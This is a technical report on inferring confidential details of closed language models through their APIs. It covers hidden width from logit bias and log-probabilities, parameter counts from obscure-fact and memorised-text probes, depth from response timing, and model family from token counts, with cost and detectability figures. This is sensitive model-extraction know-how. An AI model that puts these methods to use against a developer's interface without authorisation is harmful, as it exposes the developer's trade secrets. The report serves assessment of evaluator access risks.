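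That guess is less certain than the measurement behind it. The widths of babbage-002 (1,536) and GPT-2 XL (1,600) are not powers of two. The measured range also contains 4,608, a multiple of 128, which would fit even if no outputs were corrupted. The figure of about 4,096 is best read as an estimate with an upper limit of 4,650. The method still works with a noisy interface, but the evaluator has to judge which width the developer probably chose.

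### How OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the attack in 2020, got it working in November 2023 and warned the affected companies that December. OpenAI's customers noticed a change in early March 2024. A user dated the change to 3 March in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. Logit bias still influenced which token the model chose, but it no longer affected the returned log-probabilities. A contributor to a second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, observed the same a day later and added that users could get log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens, up from five.

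After this change, a bias on Rome would no longer bring Rome into the ranked list. The list would show the same top tokens with or without the bias. Because those tokens differ between prompts, the evaluator could not build a table with the same tokens in every column.

The change may not have prevented extraction completely. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, still treated OpenAI's interfaces as open to extraction because logit bias lets a user find the log-probability of any token. A user might, for example, force a token with a large bias and read its unbiased log-probability, if the interface returns it. That would give one value per query instead of four. The same researchers described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and with workarounds.

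Google's newer Gemini models return no log-probabilities, whereas OpenAI has kept logit bias, which its help page still described in July 2026 with a range from −100 to 100. If an agreement includes both log-probabilities and logit bias, the assessor should ask whether the bias changes the returned log-probabilities and whether the interface returns the chosen token's own log-probability, because neither is clear from the feature names.

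### One log-probability per token

The 2024 methods need logit bias. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, dropped that requirement. Their method, NightVision, uses only the log-probability of the single token that the model produces. (A second stage uses response times to estimate depth and parameter count.)

Without logit bias, the evaluator sees a token's log-probability only when the model produces that token. NightVision therefore repeats the same prompts until a few thousand tokens have each appeared in response to every prompt. Ellis and colleagues call these tokens the common set.

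The method depends on prompts after which no next token is much more likely than the rest. Ellis and colleagues search for them automatically, using strings of five random characters from sources such as Braille, Arabic and emoji. The program changes one character at a time and keeps the strings that give the most likely next token the lowest probability. It also raises the temperature to 2, which flattens the probabilities before the model draws a token. With one suitable prompt, the 100 most likely tokens held 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and 14% at the higher one. With an unsuitable prompt, they still held 34% at the higher temperature, so raising the temperature is not enough on its own.

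NightVision keeps 20,000 prompts and draws up to a million one-token replies to each. It enters the results in a table of prompts and tokens, then repeatedly deletes the row or column with the most gaps until no gaps remain. It analyzes the table much as Carlini's team did, but here the values decline smoothly, with no sudden drop at the hidden dimension. NightVision therefore estimates where the curve bends and rounds the answer up to a multiple of 128.

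The repetition is what makes the method expensive. Ellis and colleagues first analyze an idealized case in which every token is equally likely and the common set contains only tokens seen under every prompt. With V tokens in the vocabulary, D prompts and N replies to each, the expected size of the common set is:

V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)ᴺ)ᴰ

The inner part is the chance that a given token appears at least once in N replies to one prompt. Raising it to the power D gives the chance that the token appears under every prompt. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and 20,000 prompts, 800,000 replies per prompt would give a common set of only about 120 tokens, while 900,000 would give about 8,500. A model with a width of 4,096 needs a common set of more than 4,096 tokens, so in this idealized case an evaluator whose budget fell slightly short would learn almost nothing. NightVision avoids this sharp threshold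 by discarding the most difficult prompts, and in practice its error shrinks gradually as the budget grows.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters and widths from 576 to 4,096. The average error was 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. The average error was only 9% on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

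The average error of 23% somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because small models are easier. For a group of larger models, the error was about 40% even with 800 billion tokens, and the worst cases were off by 49% to 64%. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, the program was still searching for the bend between 1,655 and 3,077 when it reached its maximum budget. When the budget is too small, the result is at best a lower limit on the width, and an evaluator working on an unknown model might not be able to tell that the budget was too small.

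The researchers also worked under favorable conditions. They ran the models themselves and switched off reasoning in any model that could reason before answering. With reasoning on, the hidden vector behind the answer would differ between repeats of the same prompt, so the values in one row of the table would come from different vectors. All of the models were also much smaller than a current flagship model is likely to be.

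### What the method costs against real testing periods

NightVision needs between 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens per model, with a median of about 400 billion. To come within 30% of the true width, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini's method would with access to logit bias and one log-probability per query.

Evaluators' token budgets are unknown, so the table below again assumes nonstop querying at the limits for GPT-6 Astra's lowest customer tier, a million tokens and 5,000 requests a minute. At NightVision's maximum budget, each request uses about 40 tokens, so the median of 400 billion tokens is about 10 billion requests.

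| Length of access | Example | Tokens possible | Share of 400 billion tokens | Requests possible | Share of 10 billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | UK AISI's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (at most) | 10 billion | 2.5% | 50 million | 0.5% |
| 20 business days | EU Code of Practice, for most evaluations | 40 billion | 10% | 200 million | 2% |
| Six weeks | Transluce at OpenAI | 60 billion | 15% | 300 million | 3% |
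| Four months | Apollo at OpenAI | 175 billion | 44% | 880 million | 9% |

At these speeds, none of the evaluators could finish, even if they did no safety testing. The request limit is more restrictive than the token limit because NightVision sends an enormous number of very short queries. An interface returning many samples per request would remove much of that obstacle, and a developer might give evaluators far higher limits than it gives its smallest customers. Even so, the developer could easily spot billions of requests containing random Braille and emoji in its logs.

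An evaluator with working logit bias as well as log-probabilities can recover the hidden dimension much more easily. Carlini's team needed fewer than 40 million queries for gpt-3.5-turbo. At 5,000 a minute, that would take at most five and a half days, which fits into a one-week test. The number of queries grows roughly with the square of the width, so a model three times as wide would need about nine times as many, taking about seven weeks at the same speed or a few days with a limit ten times higher. An assessor should therefore treat the hidden dimension as exposed under this kind of access, and as fairly safe if the evaluator sees only the sampled token's log-probability and has an ordinary token budget.

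### If the interface returns no log-probabilities

Removing log-probabilities does not protect the hidden dimension if logit bias remains available. An evaluator can raise the bias on a token until the model outputs it instead of its usual top token. The bias at which the output changes equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, and a binary search finds it quickly.

Carlini and colleagues improved on this by testing many tokens at once. Their best version needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the 0.25 needed when the interface also returned log-probabilities, and its result was slightly less precise. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that an older, more expensive version of the approach would cost an evaluator about $16,000 to map all the outputs a model like gpt-3.5-turbo can produce. The estimate was about $500 when log-probabilities were available, and a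 government institute could afford either sum.

If the interface offers neither feature, the evaluator can only count how often each token appears. To measure a token's probability to within about 1% of its value, an evaluator needs to see the token about 10,000 times. If a prompt spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, that would take a billion replies. Repeating this for 4,096 prompts would take about 4 trillion replies, some 200 times NightVision's maximum. Even then, a 1% error might be too large to reveal the gap in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues suggest that other settings, such as temperature, could also leak logits through a series of queries, but they don't demonstrate it.

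The hidden dimensions of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's flagship are therefore well protected against inference by customers. Early access through the same interface does not help an evaluator infer them. They become exposed when a developer also gives evaluators log-probabilities, as Charnock and colleagues proposed.

### What the width is worth to a competitor

Evaluators can infer little about a model's total size from its hidden dimension, even when they know it precisely. Ellis and colleagues list published details of open models, many of which have the same hidden dimension of 2,048.

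| Model | Hidden dimension | Layers | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 1.5 billion | All |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 28 | 1.7 billion | All |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 36 | 3.1 billion | All |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2,048 | 16 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 48 | 30.5 billion | 3.4 billion |

The largest of these models has about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the number used per token varies much less, from 1.3 to 3.4 billion. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many per token, though its total could be much higher. A competitor who knows a model's width can thus make a reasonable guess at how much computing each token takes, but not at the model's total size.

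Finlayson and colleagues also argue that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model or copy the target's weights. Carlini's team agrees that there seem to be no immediate practical consequences, though it thinks the output matrix might help with other attacks. Both arguments are persuasive when only the width is known. A rival laboratory can learn what width works well from its own experiments, and one more data point from a model with an unknown depth, training set and number of experts would hardly change its plans.

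The width is more useful in combination with other information. It can improve an estimate of depth based on response times, and it allows comparisons between models from the same developer. If a new model has a different width from the one on sale, the developer has almost certainly trained a new network rather than continued training the old one. An evaluator can learn this before launch, while customers may never be able to confirm it.

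Finlayson and colleagues also describe how to use log-probabilities to infer what a developer has changed in a model. If the logits change but remain linear combinations of the same basis vectors, the developer has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the basis vectors change as well, it has probably retrained the whole model. An evaluator with access to several checkpoints could use this to reconstruct some of the developer's training steps. For an assessor, that is probably a better reason to restrict log-probabilities than the fact that they reveal the model's width.

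### Signatures that outsiders cannot forge

In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues describe a geometric constraint on the same outputs. Almost all current models rescale each hidden vector to roughly the same length before the final multiplication, so the vectors lie roughly on the surface of a sphere. The output matrix stretches that sphere into an ellipse with as many dimensions as the hidden vector, and every set of log-probabilities from the model corresponds to a point on the ellipse's surface.

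The ellipse would reveal more about the output matrix than the singular values do, but it is much harder to recover. The evaluator needs roughly half the square of the width in outputs, or about 10.8 million for gpt-3.5-turbo if its width is 4,650. At September 2025 prices, the researchers estimate that those outputs would cost about $150,000, and that the outputs for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo would cost over $16 million. Calculating the ellipse from the outputs is harder still. Extrapolating from small tests, the researchers estimate that it would take thousands of years for a typical model of that size, though they warn that the figure is only meant to give an intuition. They know of no faster method but cannot prove that none exists.

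Checking whether an output lies on a known ellipse, by contrast, takes little computation. The researchers tested this check on four open models and a late checkpoint of one of them, and it identified the source correctly each time. They propose that a developer could give a model's ellipse to a trusted third party, who could then verify that an output came from that model without seeing the prompt or most of the weights. The signature from the researchers' 2024 paper also identifies the model behind an output, but a dishonest provider could forge it.

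The developer would have to disclose the hidden dimension to the verifier, because the ellipse reveals it, and would have to keep returning log-probabilities after release. Disclosing the dimension would do the developer little harm. But continuing to return log-probabilities would again let every customer make the measurements that OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent, unless the developer returned log-probabilities only to the verifier.

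## Estimating parameter count from factual knowledge and response time

An evaluator who receives only text can estimate a model's parameter count but can't recover its width. The parameter count largely determines how much memory a developer needs to serve the model and influences what each answer costs, so a rival could use an estimate to judge the developer's costs and margins. In 2026, two researchers published methods that need only a model's answers. Older methods use prices and response times.

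### Why obscure facts reveal size

A model can solve an arithmetic problem it has never seen, but it can't work out the year a small town was founded. Unless it stored the year during training, it has to guess. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this difference to estimate a model's size. Better training lets small models reason as well as older, larger ones, but it doesn't shrink the space a fact takes up. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible values, so storing one takes about 9 bits (2⁹ = 512). Experiments cited by Li found that models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so each such year takes a few parameters.

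Nobody can list everything a model knows, so Li uses a sample of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Even small models memorize well-known facts because they appear so often in training data, but only larger models retain rarer facts that appear just a few times.

| Tier | Size at which models start to answer reliably | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1–0.5 billion | Capital of Norway (Oslo) |
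| 2 | 0.5–7 billion | Composer of the Enigma Variations (Elgar) |
| 3 | 7–32 billion | Year of the Battle of Hastings (1066) |
| 4 | 32–235 billion | First year of the journal *Cancer* (1948) |
| 5 | 235 billion–1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810) |
| 6 | 1–10 trillion | Research field of Jeffrey Helt (distributed systems) |
| 7 | Over 10 trillion | Country of Tadekho Hill (Canada) |

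OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the two easiest tiers. A model can't write reliable questions about facts it doesn't know, so for the harder tiers Li used Wikidata (a public database) and the publication records of computer scientists. He then gave the questions to six models of increasing capability. Each question went into the tier of the weakest model that answered it correctly, and the questions that all six got wrong went into tier 7. If a weaker model was right and a stronger one wrong, he dropped the question as probably ambiguous. A later check removed 89 more questions, mostly because several people or places shared the same name.

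Another model grades the answers. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns nothing. For questions about researchers, an answer that names the right field but gives no supporting detail earns half a point. The final score is the average of the seven tier scores.

### From a score to a size

Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line to their scores:

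score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. An evaluator with an unknown model solves the same formula for size:

parameters in billions = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159)

If an unreleased model scores 71.9%, the exponent is (0.719 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3, and the estimate is 10³ billion parameters, or one trillion.

The line fits the open models well, with size accounting for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). To test its predictions, Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the missing model's size. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.48. Estimates were within a factor of two for 72% of the models and a factor of three for 86%. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for the one-trillion estimate it runs from about 310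 billion to 3.2 trillion parameters. A rival who already assumed that a flagship has around a trillion parameters would learn little from this range.

The R² makes the method look more precise than it is for large models, because the 93 models span a very wide range of sizes. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, R² drops to 0.67, but the typical error hardly changes. The median error was a factor of 1.55 for the 34 of these models with at least 100 billion parameters. The bigger problem for flagships is that Li could fit the line to very few open models with a trillion or more parameters. His estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and he warns that the true uncertainty is wider at that size.

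An evaluator testing a new model also has to assume that a line fitted to older models still applies. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no measurable improvement in factual recall at a given size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month at a given size, so reasoning tests are a poor guide to a model's size. Scores on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual answers, hardly changed over time at a given size and tracked size closely (R² 0.90), though Li had scores for only ten models. An evaluator who runs such a test to measure how often a model makes things up may already have enough data for a rough size estimate.

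### How the scoring rule changes the estimate

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and got about 1.5 trillion. They removed 131 questions that they considered ambiguous or wrong, and found that the code didn't score answers as Li's paper described.

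That version deducted a point for every wrong answer. Small models often guess, so their scores in the hard tiers could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero. This raised the small models' overall scores and flattened the fitted line. On a flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a much larger difference in size, so the estimates for flagship models were inflated.

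In a comment on the post, Li said that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the size of closed models. His revised version, which gives the figures above, drops the deduction so that no score can be negative. It also applies other scoring rules to the same answers. Depending on the rule, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from 972 billion to 4.9 trillion parameters. The lowest estimates come from rules that fit the open models badly, but even the rules with an R² above 0.9 give estimates from 2.2 to 4.9 trillion.

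The 90% interval is calculated for a fixed scoring rule, so it leaves out this source of error. Sturb and LawrenceC had little confidence in their own estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters either, and presented it as evidence that the estimates depend on such choices. They still consider the basic idea sound, and Li's finding that recall at a given size has not improved over time held up in all their checks. An evaluator can probably learn a flagship's order of magnitude from these questions, but not much more.

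### Refusals and mixture-of-experts models

A model that knows a fact but answers "I don't know" gets the same score as one that never learned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Under Li's formula, those scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 50 billion parameters. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model, so the drop probably reflects a difference in caution more than a difference in size. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. The same problem makes the Opus models appear to shrink from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8.

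Deducting points for wrong answers partly corrects for caution, because models that guess lose more points than models that decline to answer. With the heaviest deduction Li tried, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never declines, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

An evaluator may be able to avoid the problem in ways that customers can't. A checkpoint saved before the developer trained the model to admit ignorance might answer far more questions. A helpful-only version might not, because it can still say that it doesn't know a founding year. Anyone can instruct a model to guess every time, but nobody has shown how much hidden knowledge this would recover, and the evaluator would have to refit the line using models given the same instruction.

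The estimate is a lower bound only with respect to the effect of refusals. The method can also overestimate size. For example, it put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, an error Li attributes to the model's additional training.

An evaluator can estimate a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters from its factual knowledge, but not from its width. In Li's data, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in these models' scores, while the parameters used per token explained 41%. This makes sense if such a model stores its facts across all its experts. A question about a Maine town may use different experts from a question about a Canadian mountain, so the score over 1,400 questions reflects the facts stored in all of them.

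However, the R² values of 67% and 41% overstate the advantage of total parameters over active parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that most of the models use between 10 and 40 billion parameters per token, and a narrow range lowers R² by itself. In the first version, active parameters had only a slightly larger typical error, a factor of 1.69 against 1.49 for total parameters. Total parameters are still the better reading of the score.

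### Memorized books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well models remember texts that are in almost every developer's training data. The 37 texts include *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The evaluator gives the model a fragment of 4 to 24 words and asks for the next word. Larger models get the next word right more often.

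Nikolić also included four recent, obscure texts to measure how well a model predicts words it probably hasn't memorized. For each of the 41 texts, he used six fragment lengths, 100 random positions and five wordings of the request, for a total of 123,000 prompts per model. He counted a position as correct if any of the five wordings produced the right word.

Each model ends up with 444 accuracy figures: one for each popular text and length, and another with the accuracy on the obscure texts subtracted. A standard technique, principal component analysis, combines these into the single weighted sum that best separates the models. Nikolić fitted this index, z, to the known sizes of 19 dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token:

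parameters in billions = 41.2 × e^(0.617z)

An index of 0 corresponds to about 41 billion parameters, and each additional point multiplies the size by 1.85, with an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left each model out of the fit in turn and estimated its size, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. This is more accurate than Li's results, but Nikolić used far fewer models and a narrower range of sizes, from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

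The method assumes that different developers' training data contain the popular texts in similar amounts. Nikolić can't inspect the data, but he found that models largely agree on which of these texts are easiest to continue. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.91 for the popular texts and 0.43 for the obscure ones, as one would expect if the assumption holds.

He also proposes a simpler test for which of two models is larger. It takes the average difference in accuracy on each text, then checks whether randomly flipping the signs of these differences could easily produce as large a total. Among the dense models, about 90% of the test's positive results were correct. An evaluator could use it to compare an unreleased model with the one on sale, although a difference in training could also produce a difference in accuracy.

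Neither test works as well on mixture-of-experts models, which most current flagships probably are. Nikolić reports only lower bounds for them. Each bound is either half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the new model clearly beats, whichever is higher. All 16 bounds were valid, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, got a bound of 111 billion. The formula gave 302 billion for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters, although Nikolić argues that it can't exceed a mixture-of-experts model's true total. That bound was valid only because the estimate was halved, so an evaluator can't treat these bounds as guaranteed.

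The table compares his bounds with Li's intervals for four closed models.

| Model | 90% interval, Li | Lower bound, Nikolić |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 503 billion–5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 240 billion–2.5 trillion | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 334 billion–3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 677 billion–6.9 trillion | 111 billion |

The results are compatible, but for three of the four models the lower bound does not narrow Li's interval. For the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it would raise the bottom of the range from 240 billion to 405 billion parameters. The methods can also disagree about the direction of change between models, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Haiku 4.5, where Li's score falls while Nikolić's bound rises. Refusals probably explain the difference.

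Nikolić's method requires the evaluator to switch off reasoning, because a model that reasons before answering may infer the next word without having memorized the text. He had to leave out Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series for this reason. GPT-6 Astra also offers customers no setting without reasoning, so an evaluator could use the method on it only if the developer provided one for testing.

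Li's questions can be used with reasoning switched on. Across 30 pairs of models, reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points, with effects ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. Web search has to be off, because a model could otherwise look up a fact such as a founding year instead of recalling it.

### Timing the first token

The second stage of NightVision, the method of Ellis and colleagues, works from response times. Before a model writes anything, it has to process the whole prompt. Each layer compares the prompt's tokens with one another, so doubling the length of a long prompt roughly quadruples this work. The evaluator sends long prompts, asks for very short answers and measures the time. Ellis and colleagues model it as:

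time ≈ β × layers × (prompt length)² × hidden dimension + α

The constant α covers fixed delays, and β depends on the hardware and software that serve the model. The evaluator measures open models of known depth and width to find α and β, then solves the formula for the unknown model's number of layers.

Suppose a known model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 takes 2.1 seconds to process a long prompt, including a fixed delay of 0.1 seconds. An unknown model with the same width takes 3.1 seconds on the same server. Without the fixed delay, the unknown model takes 3 seconds and the known model takes 2, so the unknown model has 1.5 times as many layers, or 48. If the evaluator had underestimated its width by 20%, they would have calculated 60 layers from the same measurement, because timing determines only the product of depth and width.

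To get from depth and width to a parameter count, Ellis and colleagues assume that the model resembles Meta's Llama 3. With the proportions of that model's 8-billion version, the formula is approximately:

parameters ≈ 2 × vocabulary size × width + 13 × layers × width²

For 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this gives about 1 billion plus 7 billion parameters, which matches the real model's 8 billion.

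When the researchers supplied the true width, NightVision's estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. When NightVision used its own estimate of the width, the average error in parameter count was about 65%. For smaller models, the error was often over 100%, because processing the prompt doesn't account for most of their response time. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, so there is no direct evidence of how the method performs on a flagship model.

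The formulas omit the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, though this number can greatly change the total parameter count. Even perfect measurements of depth and width wouldn't distinguish OLMo-2-1B from OLMoE-1B-7B, which has more than four times as many total parameters.

The dependence on β is just as serious, because a faster chip, lower numerical precision or a different way of splitting the model between chips changes the response time without changing the model. Even in the researchers' own tests, the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different value of β from the other families. Ellis and colleagues outline a correction for cases where the reference models run on different hardware, but they say they haven't tested their timing estimates in varied serving environments. An evaluator who doesn't know what hardware the developer uses can't easily tell a deep model on a fast server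 from a shallow one on a slow server. If the model reasons before answering, the wait for the answer also includes the reasoning time.

Timing takes only about 10 million tokens, but NightVision first needs more than 200 billion tokens to estimate the model's width. An evaluator who already knows the width, for example from an API with log-probabilities and working logit bias, could skip that first step.

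### Price and speed

Before these methods appeared, outsiders mostly estimated the size of closed models from their prices and response speeds. The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. According to Li, Epoch AI combines published prices and measured speeds with a model of hardware costs, and its estimates have an acknowledged uncertainty of more than a factor of two.

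Response speed can be used to estimate an upper limit on the parameters a model uses per token, because a server normally has to read all of the weights it uses for each new token. If a server can read 20 trillion bytes a second and writes 100 tokens a second for one user, it can read at most 200 billion bytes per token. That is enough for 200 billion parameters at one byte each, or 400 billion at half a byte each. The evaluator has to guess both how fast the server can read and how many bytes each parameter takes. The estimate also covers only the parameters used per token, and a mixture-of-experts model could have many more in total.

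Price sets a second upper limit on a model's size, because larger models cost more to run and a developer that doesn't sell at a loss can't spend more on each token than it charges. But outsiders don't know the profit margin, or how many customers' requests the server processes together, which greatly affects the cost per token.

Price and speed are both weaker signals before release. An unreleased model has no list price, and evaluators often don't pay for their queries. But if an agreement sets the token budget in dollars, an evaluator could work out a price per token from how quickly the balance falls. The developer may also run the test on different hardware from the commercial service, with far fewer users sharing it, so the measured speed may not resemble the speed customers later get. Once the model is on sale, any customer can see the price and measure the speed, so an evaluator has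 little advantage.

### Which methods fit inside an ordinary evaluation

The minimum times again assume the limits for GPT-6 Astra's lowest customer tier.

| Method | Requirements beyond text | Queries | Minimum time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | None | 1,400 questions | A minute or two | Factor of 3.2 either way (90% interval), plus the effect of the scoring rule |
| Popular texts | Reasoning switched off | 123,000 prompts, a few million tokens | About 25 minutes | Within a factor of two for dense models; a loose lower bound for others |
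| Timing, width already known | A clock and a known server | 10 million tokens | 10 minutes | About 53% on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters |
| Timing, width unknown | The same, plus log-probabilities | Over 200 billion tokens | About 139 days | About 65% |
| Price and speed | A list price and a known server | Very few | Minutes | More than a factor of two |

Factual questions fit into any of the testing arrangements described earlier, even a test that lasts less than a week. A developer would also find them hard to notice or forbid, because evaluators have a good reason to ask obscure questions: to measure how often a model invents answers. A developer reading its logs would more easily spot 123,000 requests to continue *Hamlet* and similar texts.

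Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP* offers all 1,400 questions under an open license, along with individual models' answers. A developer might therefore train a model on the questions, deliberately or not, which would inflate the estimate of its parameter count. Li says an evaluator could generate a new set of questions within a few hours.

Any customer can ask the same questions on the day of release, so early access usually gives an evaluator a rough size estimate a few weeks sooner. A token limit low enough to hinder that estimate would also stop most safety testing. The exposure lasts longer when an evaluator tests a model that the developer keeps for internal use, as Transluce will at OpenAI.

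## Identifying the tokenizer and the model family

Nearly every interface reports token counts, which an evaluator can use to work out which tokenizer a model has. Developers seldom change their tokenizers, and many have their own, so a match with a known tokenizer can also hint at who built the model. Outsiders have tried to identify models this way that developers previewed under code names, such as Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha.

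An evaluator testing an unreleased model already knows who developed it, so token counts are useful mainly for checking whether the model has the same tokenizer as the developer's current ones.

### Separating the text from its wrapper

The reported token count includes the user's text, any standing instructions from the developer, and the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. An evaluator can remove this overhead by subtracting one count from another. The blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) gives the example of a one-word message that uses 2,014 tokens in total. If adding the word "elephant" raises the total to 2,018, the word takes four tokens, whatever the overhead contains.

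Pony Alpha appeared in February 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. davedean sent it 17 short strings and compared the token counts with those from four public tokenizers. The table shows five of the strings.

| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, world!" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
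| "Hello world" in Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A control marker from GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Matches with Pony Alpha, all 17 strings | – | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The choice of strings matters. Six of the 17 gave the same token count with all four tokenizers, so they could not help tell the tokenizers apart. Long numbers, non-Latin scripts and control markers separated the candidates best. The emoji were the only mismatch with GLM-4, the tokenizer of the Chinese developer Z.ai, and davedean took this as a sign of a small update in a newer model. Pony Alpha was Z.ai's GLM-5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026).

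If a developer keeps its tokenizer private, an evaluator must compare token counts from two live models, and a single text can give a misleading result. Sander Land's *ctok*, an unofficial program that reproduces Anthropic's token counts, gives 10 tokens for "hello, world" on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 on Opus 4.7 and 10 on Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have the same vocabulary, and their counts differ only because Opus 4.7 has five more tokens in its wrapper, the tokens added around the text. Opus 4.6 and 4.8 have different vocabularies but reach the same total, because Opus 4.6 has three text tokens and seven wrapper tokens, while Opus 4.8 has four and six.

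### Scoring two models

The remedy is to compare many texts at once. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, sends the same texts to two models and subtracts one model's count from the other's for each text. If the tokenizers match and each wrapper has a fixed length, the difference is the same every time. The score is the share of texts that have the most common difference:

score = texts with the most common difference / texts with a valid count from both models

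Five texts are enough to work through an example.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 30 | 7 | 45 | 18 |
| Model B | 19 | 37 | 14 | 52 | 26 |
| Difference | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Four of the five differences are 7, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. Every text has equal weight, regardless of length. An ordinary correlation between the two rows of counts would be above 0.999 despite the mismatch on the fifth text.

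Chen's study would have rejected this example because it required valid counts from both models for at least 20 texts and at least 80% of the texts sent, or 24 of his 30. A round that failed either rule got no score, since a blocked request is not evidence that two models differ. Chen ran three rounds for each pair of models, averaged the scores, and excluded any pair with a failed round.

A score below 1 does not necessarily mean that the vocabularies differ. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* reports that Anthropic's counter appeared to add seven tokens to a message beginning with a letter but eight to one beginning with a digit, and that it ignored trailing line breaks. If two models treat such details differently, the difference between their counts will vary from text to text even if they share a tokenizer. Putting a section sign (§) before and after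 every text solved the problem for Anthropic's counter, and an evaluator could do the same.

### Chen's results

Chen assembled 24 pairs of models on OpenRouter. In half of the pairs, both models were from the same named family, such as two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, and in the other half they were from different developers. The 30 texts included English, Chinese, computer code, emoji, web addresses and unusual spacing. He used 12 pairs to choose a threshold and the other 12 to test it.

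In the first group, every same-family pair scored between 0.79 and 1.00, and every mixed pair between 0.27 and 0.53. Chen set the threshold at 0.725, which separated these pairs perfectly, and did not change it afterward. The threshold worked much less well on the second group.

| Result | Development pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a valid score | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Same-family pairs above the threshold | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
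| Different-family pairs below the threshold | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Six held-out pairs had no valid score because OpenRouter limited the number of requests, Google's Gemini models returned answers without token counts, or the account's data settings excluded a model. The remaining six pairs are too few for precise error rates. The 95% interval for the share of same-family pairs the method detects is 15% to 85%. Chen found no false matches, but with only two different-family pairs, the true rate of correct rejections could be as low as 34%.

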